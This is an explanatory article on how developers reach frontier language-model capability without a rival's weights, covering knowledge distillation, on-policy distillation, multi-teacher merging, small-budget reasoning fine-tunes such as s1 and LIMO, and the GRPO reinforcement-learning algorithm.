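# Distillation and cheap post-training: reaching frontier AI capability without the weights

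## Why would anyone need the weights, and what are the other routes?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, but an outsider can also use it to gain some of the ability of someone else's model. A related technique with the same aim is to download a freely available model and give it a modest amount of further training. Both techniques drew wide attention in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model called R1 and OpenAI accused the company of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

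These techniques matter because most of the leading companies sell access to their best models but don't release the weights, the very long list of numbers that makes up each model.

### Weights, pretraining and post-training

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength called a weight, or parameter. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes, and the final weights store what the model has learned.

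Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* At one byte per weight, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which still fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

Developers train a model in two broad stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the first, pretraining, as a run of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model works through billions or trillions of examples, and a language model nearly always learns by predicting the next token. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language, facts and code, but it only continues the text it receives. A user who types a question may get an answer or more questions of the same kind.

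Post-training covers everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good answers, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training strengthens the tendencies behind the ones that earn a reward. Sometimes the reward reflects human raters' preferences. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the final number is correct or the program passes its tests. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It has done much to produce reasoning models, which write out their step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer.

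The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates pretraining's demand for computing power as high and post-training's as moderate. It also finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs. If much of what makes a recent model good comes from post-training, which needs less computing power, an outsider who already has a decent base model can try to make the same improvements.

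### What a customer receives

Most customers use a leading model through a chat application or an API, which lets their own software send prompts to the model and receive answers. The model runs on the provider's machines, and the customer pays for use. The provider can log requests, refuse some of them, suspend an account or withdraw the model. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, but the adjusted weights normally stay with the provider.

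A model's answers carry less information than it computes. Before writing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token it might write next. The original technical form of distillation requires matching those probabilities. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out that APIs do not give customers what they would need to do this properly. Customers receive text, and many providers hide the reasoning trace or show only a summary of it.

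*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. People often call such models "open source", though most developers who release weights keep back the training data and code. A provider can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them once people have saved copies. Even with the weights, not everyone can use the largest models, since, as Tse and colleagues note, running and fine-tuning them takes substantial compute and expertise.

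### Why governments and companies guard the weights

Copying a model's weights is cheap, and it gives the copier the results of training without the expense of the compute, data and methods behind them. The copy also runs without the provider's limits. RAND, a US research organisation, based its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* on this argument. The copier still needs hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of the network, but the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, which may themselves reveal it. RAND cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. These figures are old, but they give an idea of the ratio, since the training money would have paid for about 15 trillion tokens of output. Whoever holds the file can also remove the model's safeguards and use it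 unmonitored, so governments see a security problem as well as a commercial one. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he spent almost half his time thinking about "protecting that one file".

### Three routes to someone else's capability

A company or state may want an ability that another developer's model already has. It could repeat all the development work, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of doing so at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. There are three ways to avoid most of that cost.

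**Taking the weights** mainly requires access, through a break-in or an insider, and then only enough compute to run the model. The thief gets the original model, including abilities nobody has noticed yet. It is unclear how often this happens. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently, and cited a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true if a leak by someone with legitimate access does not count as theft, and successful spies would keep a theft secret anyway. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relays a Financial Times report that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's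 five security levels. That may be enough against criminals, but not against the most skilled state hackers.

**Training on the model's outputs** requires a large number of the teacher's answers, a student model, the compute to train it and the skill to choose what to train on. A developer can collect the answers through an ordinary account, without a break-in, although providers' terms generally forbid using them to build a competitor. The skill is easy to underrate. Lambert reports many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, and he regards the process as a research problem. This route also depends on which models the provider chooses to sell. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes that a company could reserve its most powerful models for itself or for selected customers, in which case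 other developers could not collect those models' answers.

**Post-training an open base model** requires a good base model that someone has already released, suitable examples or problems with checkable answers, enough compute for the training run, and people who know how to run it. It needs nothing from the developer whose model the newcomer hopes to match, but it depends heavily on whoever paid for the pretraining being willing to share the result. Reinforcement learning can also become expensive as it is scaled up, because the model must generate all its own attempts. According to Interconnects, generating these attempts uses most of the compute, and text from another model cannot replace them.

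In practice, developers mix the last two routes. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned open Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba on the outputs of its own R1, which was both distillation and post-training of an open model. The distinction is still useful, because a provider can try to stop customers from collecting its outputs but can't control what people do with someone else's open model.

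Know-how helps on all of these routes and is hard to secure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, while training methods are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. It cites an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. So a latecomer spends less than the pioneer did to reach the same performance, even without copying anything.

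### What counts as frontier capability

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, so the standard for catching up keeps changing. Researchers usually measure how far behind a model is as a lag in time. They take its score on a test and look up when the best closed model first reached that score. A six-month lag means that the model can do, on that test, what the frontier could do six months earlier. The lag depends on which test is used, and people who disagree about whether someone has matched the frontier often have different tests in mind.

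The least demanding standard is a narrow benchmark, a fixed set of problems in one field, such as competition mathematics or graduate-level science questions. A developer can train specifically for it and choose which results to publish, and some of the questions may be in the training data. Moonshot AI reported results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, so whether it had caught up depends on the rival and the benchmark. Public benchmarks can also make models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found that open models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

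Broad ability is a harder standard, because a model has to do well on many kinds of task. Epoch AI estimates it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one scale. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual scores are imprecise enough that their ranges can overlap. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, scored 151.6, with a range of about 148 to 159, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, with a range of 155 to 166. The lag can also be longer in particular areas than the combined score suggests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

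The third standard is long agent tasks. An agent is a model that works on its own through many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Small differences in reliability compound here. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from an error, it finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time; at 98% per step the figure drops to 13%. Two models that look nearly identical on short questions can therefore be far apart on a day's work. (Real agents do catch some of their own mistakes, so this overstates the effect.)

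METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a software task would take a skilled person if an agent has a 50% chance of completing it. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's mid-2025 models about level with the frontier of late 2024. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is updated with new results and now uses a larger set of tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same distinction in its cyber tests. It gives models narrow tasks that check particular skills, and separately tests whether they can plan and carry out an attack on a simulated network from start to finish. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities.

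None of these lags measures what distillation achieves, because the developers of the leading open-weight models also do their own pretraining and invent their own methods. Their models would have some ability even without a teacher. The lags do show how close to the frontier a model can come when its developer has no access to a rival's weights. They don't show how much of that closeness comes from the rival's outputs and how much from cheap training on top of an open model. They also leave open the larger question of how far those two routes can replace having the weights, by which of the three standards, and at what cost.

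## How does a model learn from a stronger model's outputs?

A language model can learn from another model's text in much the same way as it learns from text that people wrote, but the original method of distillation needed more than text. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network on the probabilities computed by a large, slow one, the teacher, to transfer what it had learned to a network that could serve many users. Usually only a developer who owns the teacher can do this. Later methods differ mainly in how much access to the teacher they require.

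### Learning from probabilities

A network that chooses among several options, such as labels for a picture or the next token in a sentence, first computes a raw score for each option, called a logit. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$, $q_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose a model is continuing "The cat sat on the" and gives "mat" a logit of 2, "sofa" 1 and "roof" 0. At temperature 1, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 2, they are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order stays the same, but the two less likely words get a larger share of the probability.

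An ordinary training example contains only the word that actually came next. If that word is "mat", training raises the probability of "mat" and lowers that of every other word, sensible or not. The teacher's probabilities, called soft targets, also show that "sofa" is a reasonable continuation and a better one than "roof". Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a good network will very rarely mistake for a garbage truck, and far more rarely for a carrot. These small probabilities reflect what the teacher treats as similar, which affects how it handles cases it wasn't trained on.

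Raising the temperature makes the small probabilities large enough to learn from. In another of their examples, the stronger model gives a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. At temperature 1, both numbers are too small to affect training much. At temperature 20, the 3 gets about half as much probability as the 2, and the 7 gets a little over a third as much.

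The student trains at the same high temperature and returns to temperature 1 afterwards. If the correct answers are available, the developer can add a second term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$L = T^2\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \log q_i\Bigr) + \lambda\,\bigl(-\log q_{\text{correct}}\bigr)$$

The first term compares the teacher's probabilities $p_i$ with the student's $q_i$, both at temperature $T$. The second is the ordinary loss for the correct answer at temperature 1, and it usually works best with a low weight $\lambda$. Raising the temperature shrinks the first term's influence on the student's weights by a factor of $T^2$, so multiplying that term by $T^2$ keeps the balance between the two roughly constant.

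Hinton and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student missed 133 of the 1,010 3s in the test. After they raised a single constant that controlled how readily it answered "3", it recognised 98.6% of them, though they chose that constant using the test images, which inflates the result. The student had learned a good deal about a digit it had never seen because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits reflected how much each image resembled a 3.

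### Learning from text alone

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every position in a text, so a developer can train a student model to match the teacher's probabilities at each position. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) calls this word-level distillation and compares it with a method that needs only the text the teacher generates.

Kim and Rush wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for whole translations. Computing these directly is infeasible, since a 20-word sentence drawn from a 50,000-word vocabulary has about $10^{94}$ possible versions. They therefore replaced all the versions with one translation to which the teacher gave a high probability. They trained a teacher, had it translate the training sentences, and trained the student on those translations as if people had written them.

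BLEU scores a translation by how closely it overlaps with a human one. On English to German, with each model choosing its most likely word at every step, the student scored 14.7 BLEU without distillation, 15.4 with the word-level method and 18.9 with the text-only method. The teacher, which had more than twice as many parameters, scored 17.7 in the same way and 19.5 with a slower search through alternative translations. The text-only method's advantage over the word-level method was less consistent on Thai to English, where the word-level student scored slightly higher when both used the slower search.

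Kim and Rush suggest that less information can produce a better student because a small model wastes capacity when it tries to reproduce every translation the teacher might give. On average, their text-trained student put 16.9% of its probability on a single translation, compared with 0.9% for the ordinary student. It also became worse at predicting the human translations word by word, even as its own translations improved.

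The teacher's text is a sample from its probabilities. If the teacher gives "mat" a 67% probability of continuing the sentence about the cat, "mat" will turn up in about 67 of 100 sampled continuations. On average, a student that trains on the samples gets the same signal as one that trains on the soft targets. But a customer has to buy many samples to estimate the probabilities that the teacher's owner can read directly in a single pass.

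Even if closed models' APIs returned these probabilities, customers often couldn't train a student to match them token by token. Lambert notes in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training that this requires the teacher and student to share a tokenizer, the scheme that divides text into tokens. If one model treats "unhappiness" as a single token and the other divides it into three, their lists of possible next tokens don't match. Training on the teacher's text avoids this problem because the student can divide the text with its own tokenizer. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) reports that researchers have begun to extend token-level methods to models with different tokenizers.

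### From prompts to a trained student

To distil from text, a developer chooses prompts, collects the teacher's answers, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a careful version of this process. Alibaba's Qwen team used its own models to produce the answers, but none of these steps requires owning the teacher.

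The team began with problems in mathematics, programming, logic and science that came with a reference answer or a set of tests. It removed problems whose answers it could not easily check. It also removed problems that an older model could already solve without step-by-step reasoning, because these would have taught the student to guess.

Then the team had QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, write several answers to each remaining question, including the reasoning traces. Traces make these datasets much larger. By Lambert's approximate figures, Stanford Alpaca, a dataset of chat answers from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, had 1.2 million prompts and 10 billion tokens. The average rose from about 190 tokens per prompt to more than 8,000. Lambert reports that, with closed models' traces hidden, developers have turned more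 often to open models as teachers.

The Qwen team then filtered the answers, discarding any with a wrong result, heavy repetition, obvious guesswork, a summary that contradicted the reasoning, or an inappropriate mixture of languages. It also removed answers that looked too much like its held-out evaluation questions. When QwQ-32B repeatedly failed on a problem, people checked its answers by hand.

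Filtering lets the student train on better solutions than the teacher typically produces. If a teacher solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, eight independent attempts will include at least one correct solution about 94% of the time. The developer can keep a correct solution and discard the rest. However, checking the final answer can let through solutions with bad reasoning, and many tasks have no answer that a program can check.

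The last step is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, which changes the student most where it had given the teacher's token a low probability. The returns diminish as the dataset grows. In *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, fine-tuning on answers to 400,000 prompts brought an 8-billion-parameter base model to 60% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 questions from a US school mathematics competition. The company estimates that reaching 70% the same way would take about 2 million prompts.

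### When the student leaves the teacher's path

A student trained only on the teacher's text learns to continue what the teacher wrote. When it generates text itself, it has to continue what it has already written, including any mistakes. If it makes an error that the teacher never makes, it has had no examples of how to recover, so it becomes more likely to make another. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias.

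The damage can grow much faster than the length of the answer. Suppose the student makes one error in every 10,000 tokens, and each error ruins everything after it. An answer of 100 tokens loses half a token on average, and one of 1,000 tokens loses nearly 50. Lambert gives the general bound from research on imitation learning, where a machine learns a task by copying an expert. With an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step, the expected loss over $L$ steps can grow as fast as $\epsilon L^2$. If the expert also shows the learner what to do in the situations the learner reaches, the bound falls to $\epsilon L$. Lambert treats this as an analogy for language models, where a token is rarely simply right or wrong. Reasoning models can also catch some of their own errors, but their reasoning traces may run to thousands of tokens, so compounding errors remain a concern.

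On-policy distillation applies the same remedy. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability of each token given those before it. Training then makes the student more likely to produce the tokens to which the teacher assigned a high probability, and less likely to produce the others. Thinking Machines compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner will seldom reach, reinforcement learning to playing without a coach and hearing only who won, and on-policy distillation to having a strong player grade each of your own moves.

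The usual objective is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_{\mathcal T}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S}\Bigl[\sum_t \log p_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log p_{\mathcal T}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Bigr]$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the student's answer, and $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$. The student's probabilities are $p_S$ and the teacher's are $p_{\mathcal T}$. Training reduces the expected difference between the two logarithms, so the reward for each token is $\log p_{\mathcal T} - \log p_S$. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is about −2.3. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.9, the reward is about +0.4.

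The "reverse" in reverse KL refers to which model's text the average covers. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text minimises the forward KL, which averages over that text and heavily penalises the student for giving almost no probability to something the teacher sometimes generates. The student therefore has to spread its probability over everything the teacher might generate. Reverse KL averages over the student's text instead. It mainly penalises text the teacher would not generate, with little penalty for leaving out some of what the teacher would, so the student can concentrate on one good way of answering.

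In an example from Thinking Machines, a small student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, although the correct answer was zero because the ice would melt. A much larger teacher model penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalise the final answer, which followed predictably from what the student had already written.

With this method, the student learns only from what it writes, so it can't pick up an approach it never tries. *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) notes that the student should already perform adequately. Developers therefore usually begin with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers.

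### Cheaper than searching for the answer

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The team had already fine-tuned this model on the outputs of larger Qwen models. The comparison used only mathematics and programming problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPU hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
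| Starting model | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | not given |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave higher scores than reinforcement learning for a tenth of the GPU hours. Those hours don't include training the teacher, and the largest Qwen3 models had been through reinforcement learning. A company training a whole family of models still saves compute, because one expensive teacher can serve many students. A newcomer can make the same saving only if somebody else has trained the teacher and lets the newcomer use its probabilities.

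The report also found that distillation increased the share of AIME problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning didn't. On AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, the share rose from 90.0% to 93.3%, a difference of one question.

Thinking Machines reproduced the approach with the base model that had reached 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70% in about 150 training steps, using roughly 77,000 prompts. The company estimates that reaching 70% through more fine-tuning on the teacher's text would have taken nine times as much compute if the text already existed, and about 30 times as much if the developer had to generate it. Both estimates rely on the extrapolation to 2 million prompts, a scale the experiment did not test.

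In a further experiment, the company compared this method directly with reinforcement learning. It first improved a base model with reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 training steps, while the reinforcement learning had taken 70. The company estimated that teaching the copy took 50 to 100 times less compute overall. This is close to a best case, since the teacher was a lightly changed version of the student. In a variation, the student nearly matched the teacher after training on 5,120 graded attempts at a single mathematics problem.

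Part of the explanation is that the teacher's probabilities give the student feedback at every token, while reinforcement learning with a final check gives one result per attempt, however long the attempt is. Thinking Machines also argues that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for strategies that work. Once a model has found a good strategy, another model can learn it without repeating the failures. According to the same post, pretraining involves vastly more information and is very difficult to distil. The savings therefore apply to post-training, and the student still needs a good base model.

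### Several teachers for one student

In 2026, many developers began to use on-policy distillation to combine specialised models into one. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a shift from a single series of training stages to training many specialised models and then merging their abilities. Developers do this because training a model to do better at one thing, such as programming, often makes it worse at another.

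The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes the method in three stages. Xiaomi first fine-tunes a general model. Next, it uses reinforcement learning to make separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming, web search and safety. Finally, the general model becomes the student and answers prompts from every area, and the specialist in that area scores the tokens in each answer. Developers can also add a reward for getting the final answer right, so that the student doesn't learn only from the specialists.

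Xiaomi compared the finished student with the best teacher on 12 benchmarks, and the student scored higher on eight. On five of the 12, the "best teacher" was the student itself before this stage, so those results mainly test whether it had lost any ability. It beat its teacher on five of the other seven. On AIME 2025, it rose from 89.3 to 94.1, just above the teacher's 93.9. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, it scored 45.4 to the teacher's 51.7, and its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. The student kept most of what the specialists had learned, but these scores don't support the report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in all domains.

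Others have used the method on a similar scale. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging 12 specialists of 250 billion parameters each, which were too large to keep on the chips together, so the developers swapped them in and out. DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). The student in these systems can compare its probabilities with the teacher's across the whole vocabulary, but this isn't essential. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained with seven specialist teachers. Its developers could have used the full probabilities but used only the probability the teacher gave to each token the student chose.

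Multi-teacher on-policy distillation may not be necessary. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned fine-tuning on the teachers' text matched it, and averaging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) points out that the teachers also limit what a student can learn from this loss, and its developers add reinforcement learning afterwards to try to get past that limit.

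The teacher can also be a version of the same model rather than a stronger one. Thinking Machines fine-tuned a model partly on internal company documents, and its score for following instructions dropped from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the earlier version as the teacher raised the score to 83%, and the model kept its knowledge of the documents. Lambert describes a related method that the software company Cursor used to train Composer 2.5, a model built on the open-weight Kimi K2.5. When the model makes a known kind of mistake, a judge inserts a hint into the text. The model with the hint then serves as the teacher for the same model without it.

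### Teachers as graders and task writers

A stronger model can provide the rewards for reinforcement learning, even when the developer can't see its probabilities. The developer sends the stronger model a question and the student model's attempt, asks for a score, and uses that score as the reward, so the student doesn't have to imitate the stronger model's wording.

Using a model as a grader is most useful where a simple program cannot check the answer. The Qwen team had an older Qwen model compare attempts with a reference answer, which avoided marking correct answers wrong because of their phrasing. Xiaomi had a model grade qualities such as helpfulness against a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. A rubric can require exactly five objects from different cultures and periods, and give credit for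 clear and engaging writing.

Lambert estimates that a human judgement of which answer is better costs $1 to $10 or more, while a model's judgement costs less than a cent. But model graders have systematic faults, and he cites research that found them inconsistent and biased towards their own writing. A human grader's errors are more random, so they partly average out over many judgements, but a student model can learn a model grader's bias as though it were part of the task.

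Stronger models can also write the tasks. Lambert describes developers giving a model a few example prompts and asking it for more, or using it to check answers for reinforcement learning. Even a developer with plenty of real material may generate many of its tasks. Xiaomi generated the prompts for 230,000 of the roughly 320,000 tasks it used to train its agents. It built search questions by following a chain of linked facts from a starting point and obscuring some details, so it already knew the answers. For 50,000 of the tasks, it generated the software environment too.

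### What each kind of access permits

For on-policy distillation, an API has to accept the student's text and return the teacher's probability for each token in it. Probabilities for only the teacher's own text aren't enough. With an open-weight teacher, anyone can get the probabilities they need by running the model on their own hardware.

| What the outsider has | What it permits | What is missing |
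|---|---|---|
| Final answers as text | Fine-tuning on the answers; using the teacher to grade attempts or write tasks | The teacher's working and its probabilities |
| Answers with full reasoning traces | Fine-tuning on complete worked solutions as well | Token-by-token scoring of the student's own attempts |
| Token probabilities for the teacher's own text | Learning from soft targets, most easily with a shared tokenizer; a short list of likely tokens gives only part of the signal | The teacher's probabilities for text the student writes |
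| Token probabilities for text the outsider submits | On-policy distillation, even with one number per token; also easiest with a shared tokenizer | The ability to run or modify the teacher independently |
| Full weights | All of the above without the provider's limits, plus running, fine-tuning or merging the teacher itself | The training data and code, unless the developer releases them |

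## How much reasoning can a small training budget add?

A developer can train a model to reason by fine-tuning it on another model's reasoning traces, if those are readable, or by using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which requires no teacher model. In early 2025, several university groups tested how little fine-tuning or reinforcement learning it takes to turn an ordinary open model into a reasoning model. They worked mostly on competition mathematics, and their headline prices ranged from $9 to $4,500. Those models are now old, but small-budget projects in 2026 still use both methods.

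### Fine-tuning on reasoning traces

Three of these projects, Sky-T1, s1 and LIMO, started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions but not to write long reasoning traces.

NovaSky's *Sky-T1*, a January 2025 post from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, describes the earliest of them. The group collected solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, and discarded those with wrong answers. They then used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the rest in a tidier format. This produced 17,000 examples, mostly in mathematics and programming. Fine-tuning took 19 hours on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, and cost about $450 at a cloud company's prices.

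*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 examples. The researchers gathered 59,029 questions and used the API of Google's Gemini Flash Thinking to generate a reasoning trace and answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already solve, then picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. Only 53.6% of the chosen solutions were correct, but the researchers kept the wrong ones to teach the process of reasoning rather than the answers. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU hours, which would cost about $20 at NovaSky's rate of roughly $3 per hour.

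The s1 model also used a technique called budget forcing when it answered questions. When the model would stop reasoning too early, the software blocks the end-of-reasoning marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues and sometimes corrects a mistake. This raised the score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more correct answers out of 30.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of training examples to 817. They started with tens of millions of problems and kept a small set on which even strong reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, often failed. They collected solutions from official answer keys, human experts and several models, including R1, then selected those that explained the difficult steps at length and checked intermediate results. The researchers emphasized the number of examples rather than the cost, but fine-tuning a model of this size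 on so few examples should cost tens of dollars, as it did for s1.

The table shows percentage scores before and after fine-tuning. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Project | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 16.7 → 43.3 | 76.2 → 82.4 | 45.5 → 56.8 |
| s1, with budget forcing | 1,000 | 26.7 → 56.7 | 84.0 → 93.0 | 49.0 → 59.6 |
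| LIMO | 817 | 16.5 → 57.1 | 79.4 → 94.8 | 48.0 → 66.7 |

The "before" scores should be identical, since all three projects began with the same model. On AIME 2024 they differ by 10 points. The groups tested differently: the s1 team took one answer per question, with the model always choosing its most likely token, while the LIMO team averaged 16 varied attempts. So a difference of a few points between these projects means little. The gains of 27 to 41 points on AIME are too large to explain that way. (LIMO's abstract describes an even larger jump, from 6.5% to 57.1%, but the lower figure belongs to the same starting model after someone else's 100,000 examples had made it worse.)

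The choice of examples mattered more than their number. When the s1 team picked 1,000 examples at random from the same pool, the model reached 36.7% on AIME 2024. With examples chosen only for variety, it got 26.7%, no better than before training. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU hours and gave 53.3%, compared with 50.0% for the team's chosen 1,000 without the "Wait" trick. The test has only 30 questions, too few to reliably tell which of those two is better, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the full set.

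A better teacher helps too. In the s1 team's comparison, Bespoke-32B scored 63.3% on AIME 2024 after training on 17,000 examples from R1. Sky-T1, trained on the same number of examples from QwQ, scored 20 points lower. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the s1 team later replaced the Gemini traces with R1's for its s1.1 models.

The starting model matters most. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned an older Alibaba model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. The two have the same architecture, but the newer one was pretrained on better mathematics and code. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) treats the s1 result as evidence that the reasoning ability was latent in the pretrained weights.

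### How GRPO learns from right and wrong answers

For reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, most small-budget projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a 2024 algorithm that DeepSeek used to train R1. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well the model will do, then measures each attempt against that prediction. GRPO doesn't need the second network because it compares several attempts at the same problem with each other.

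One round of training goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of different attempts at a problem, for example eight.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two of the eight are correct.
3. The algorithm works out how far each reward is from the group's average. This is the attempt's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the mean reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Here the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$.
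4. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Training makes the tokens of the two correct attempts more likely and those of the six wrong attempts less likely.
5. The model moves on to other problems and writes new attempts with its updated weights.

The fourth step needs a limit, because eight attempts are weak evidence and a large change could damage the model. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, give the usual objective, which training tries to increase:

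$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr)$$

$G$ is the number of attempts, and $|y_i|$ is the length of attempt $i$ in tokens. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token whose probability started at 0.30 in a correct attempt gets no further upward push once it reaches 0.36. In a wrong attempt, the downward push stops at 0.24. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

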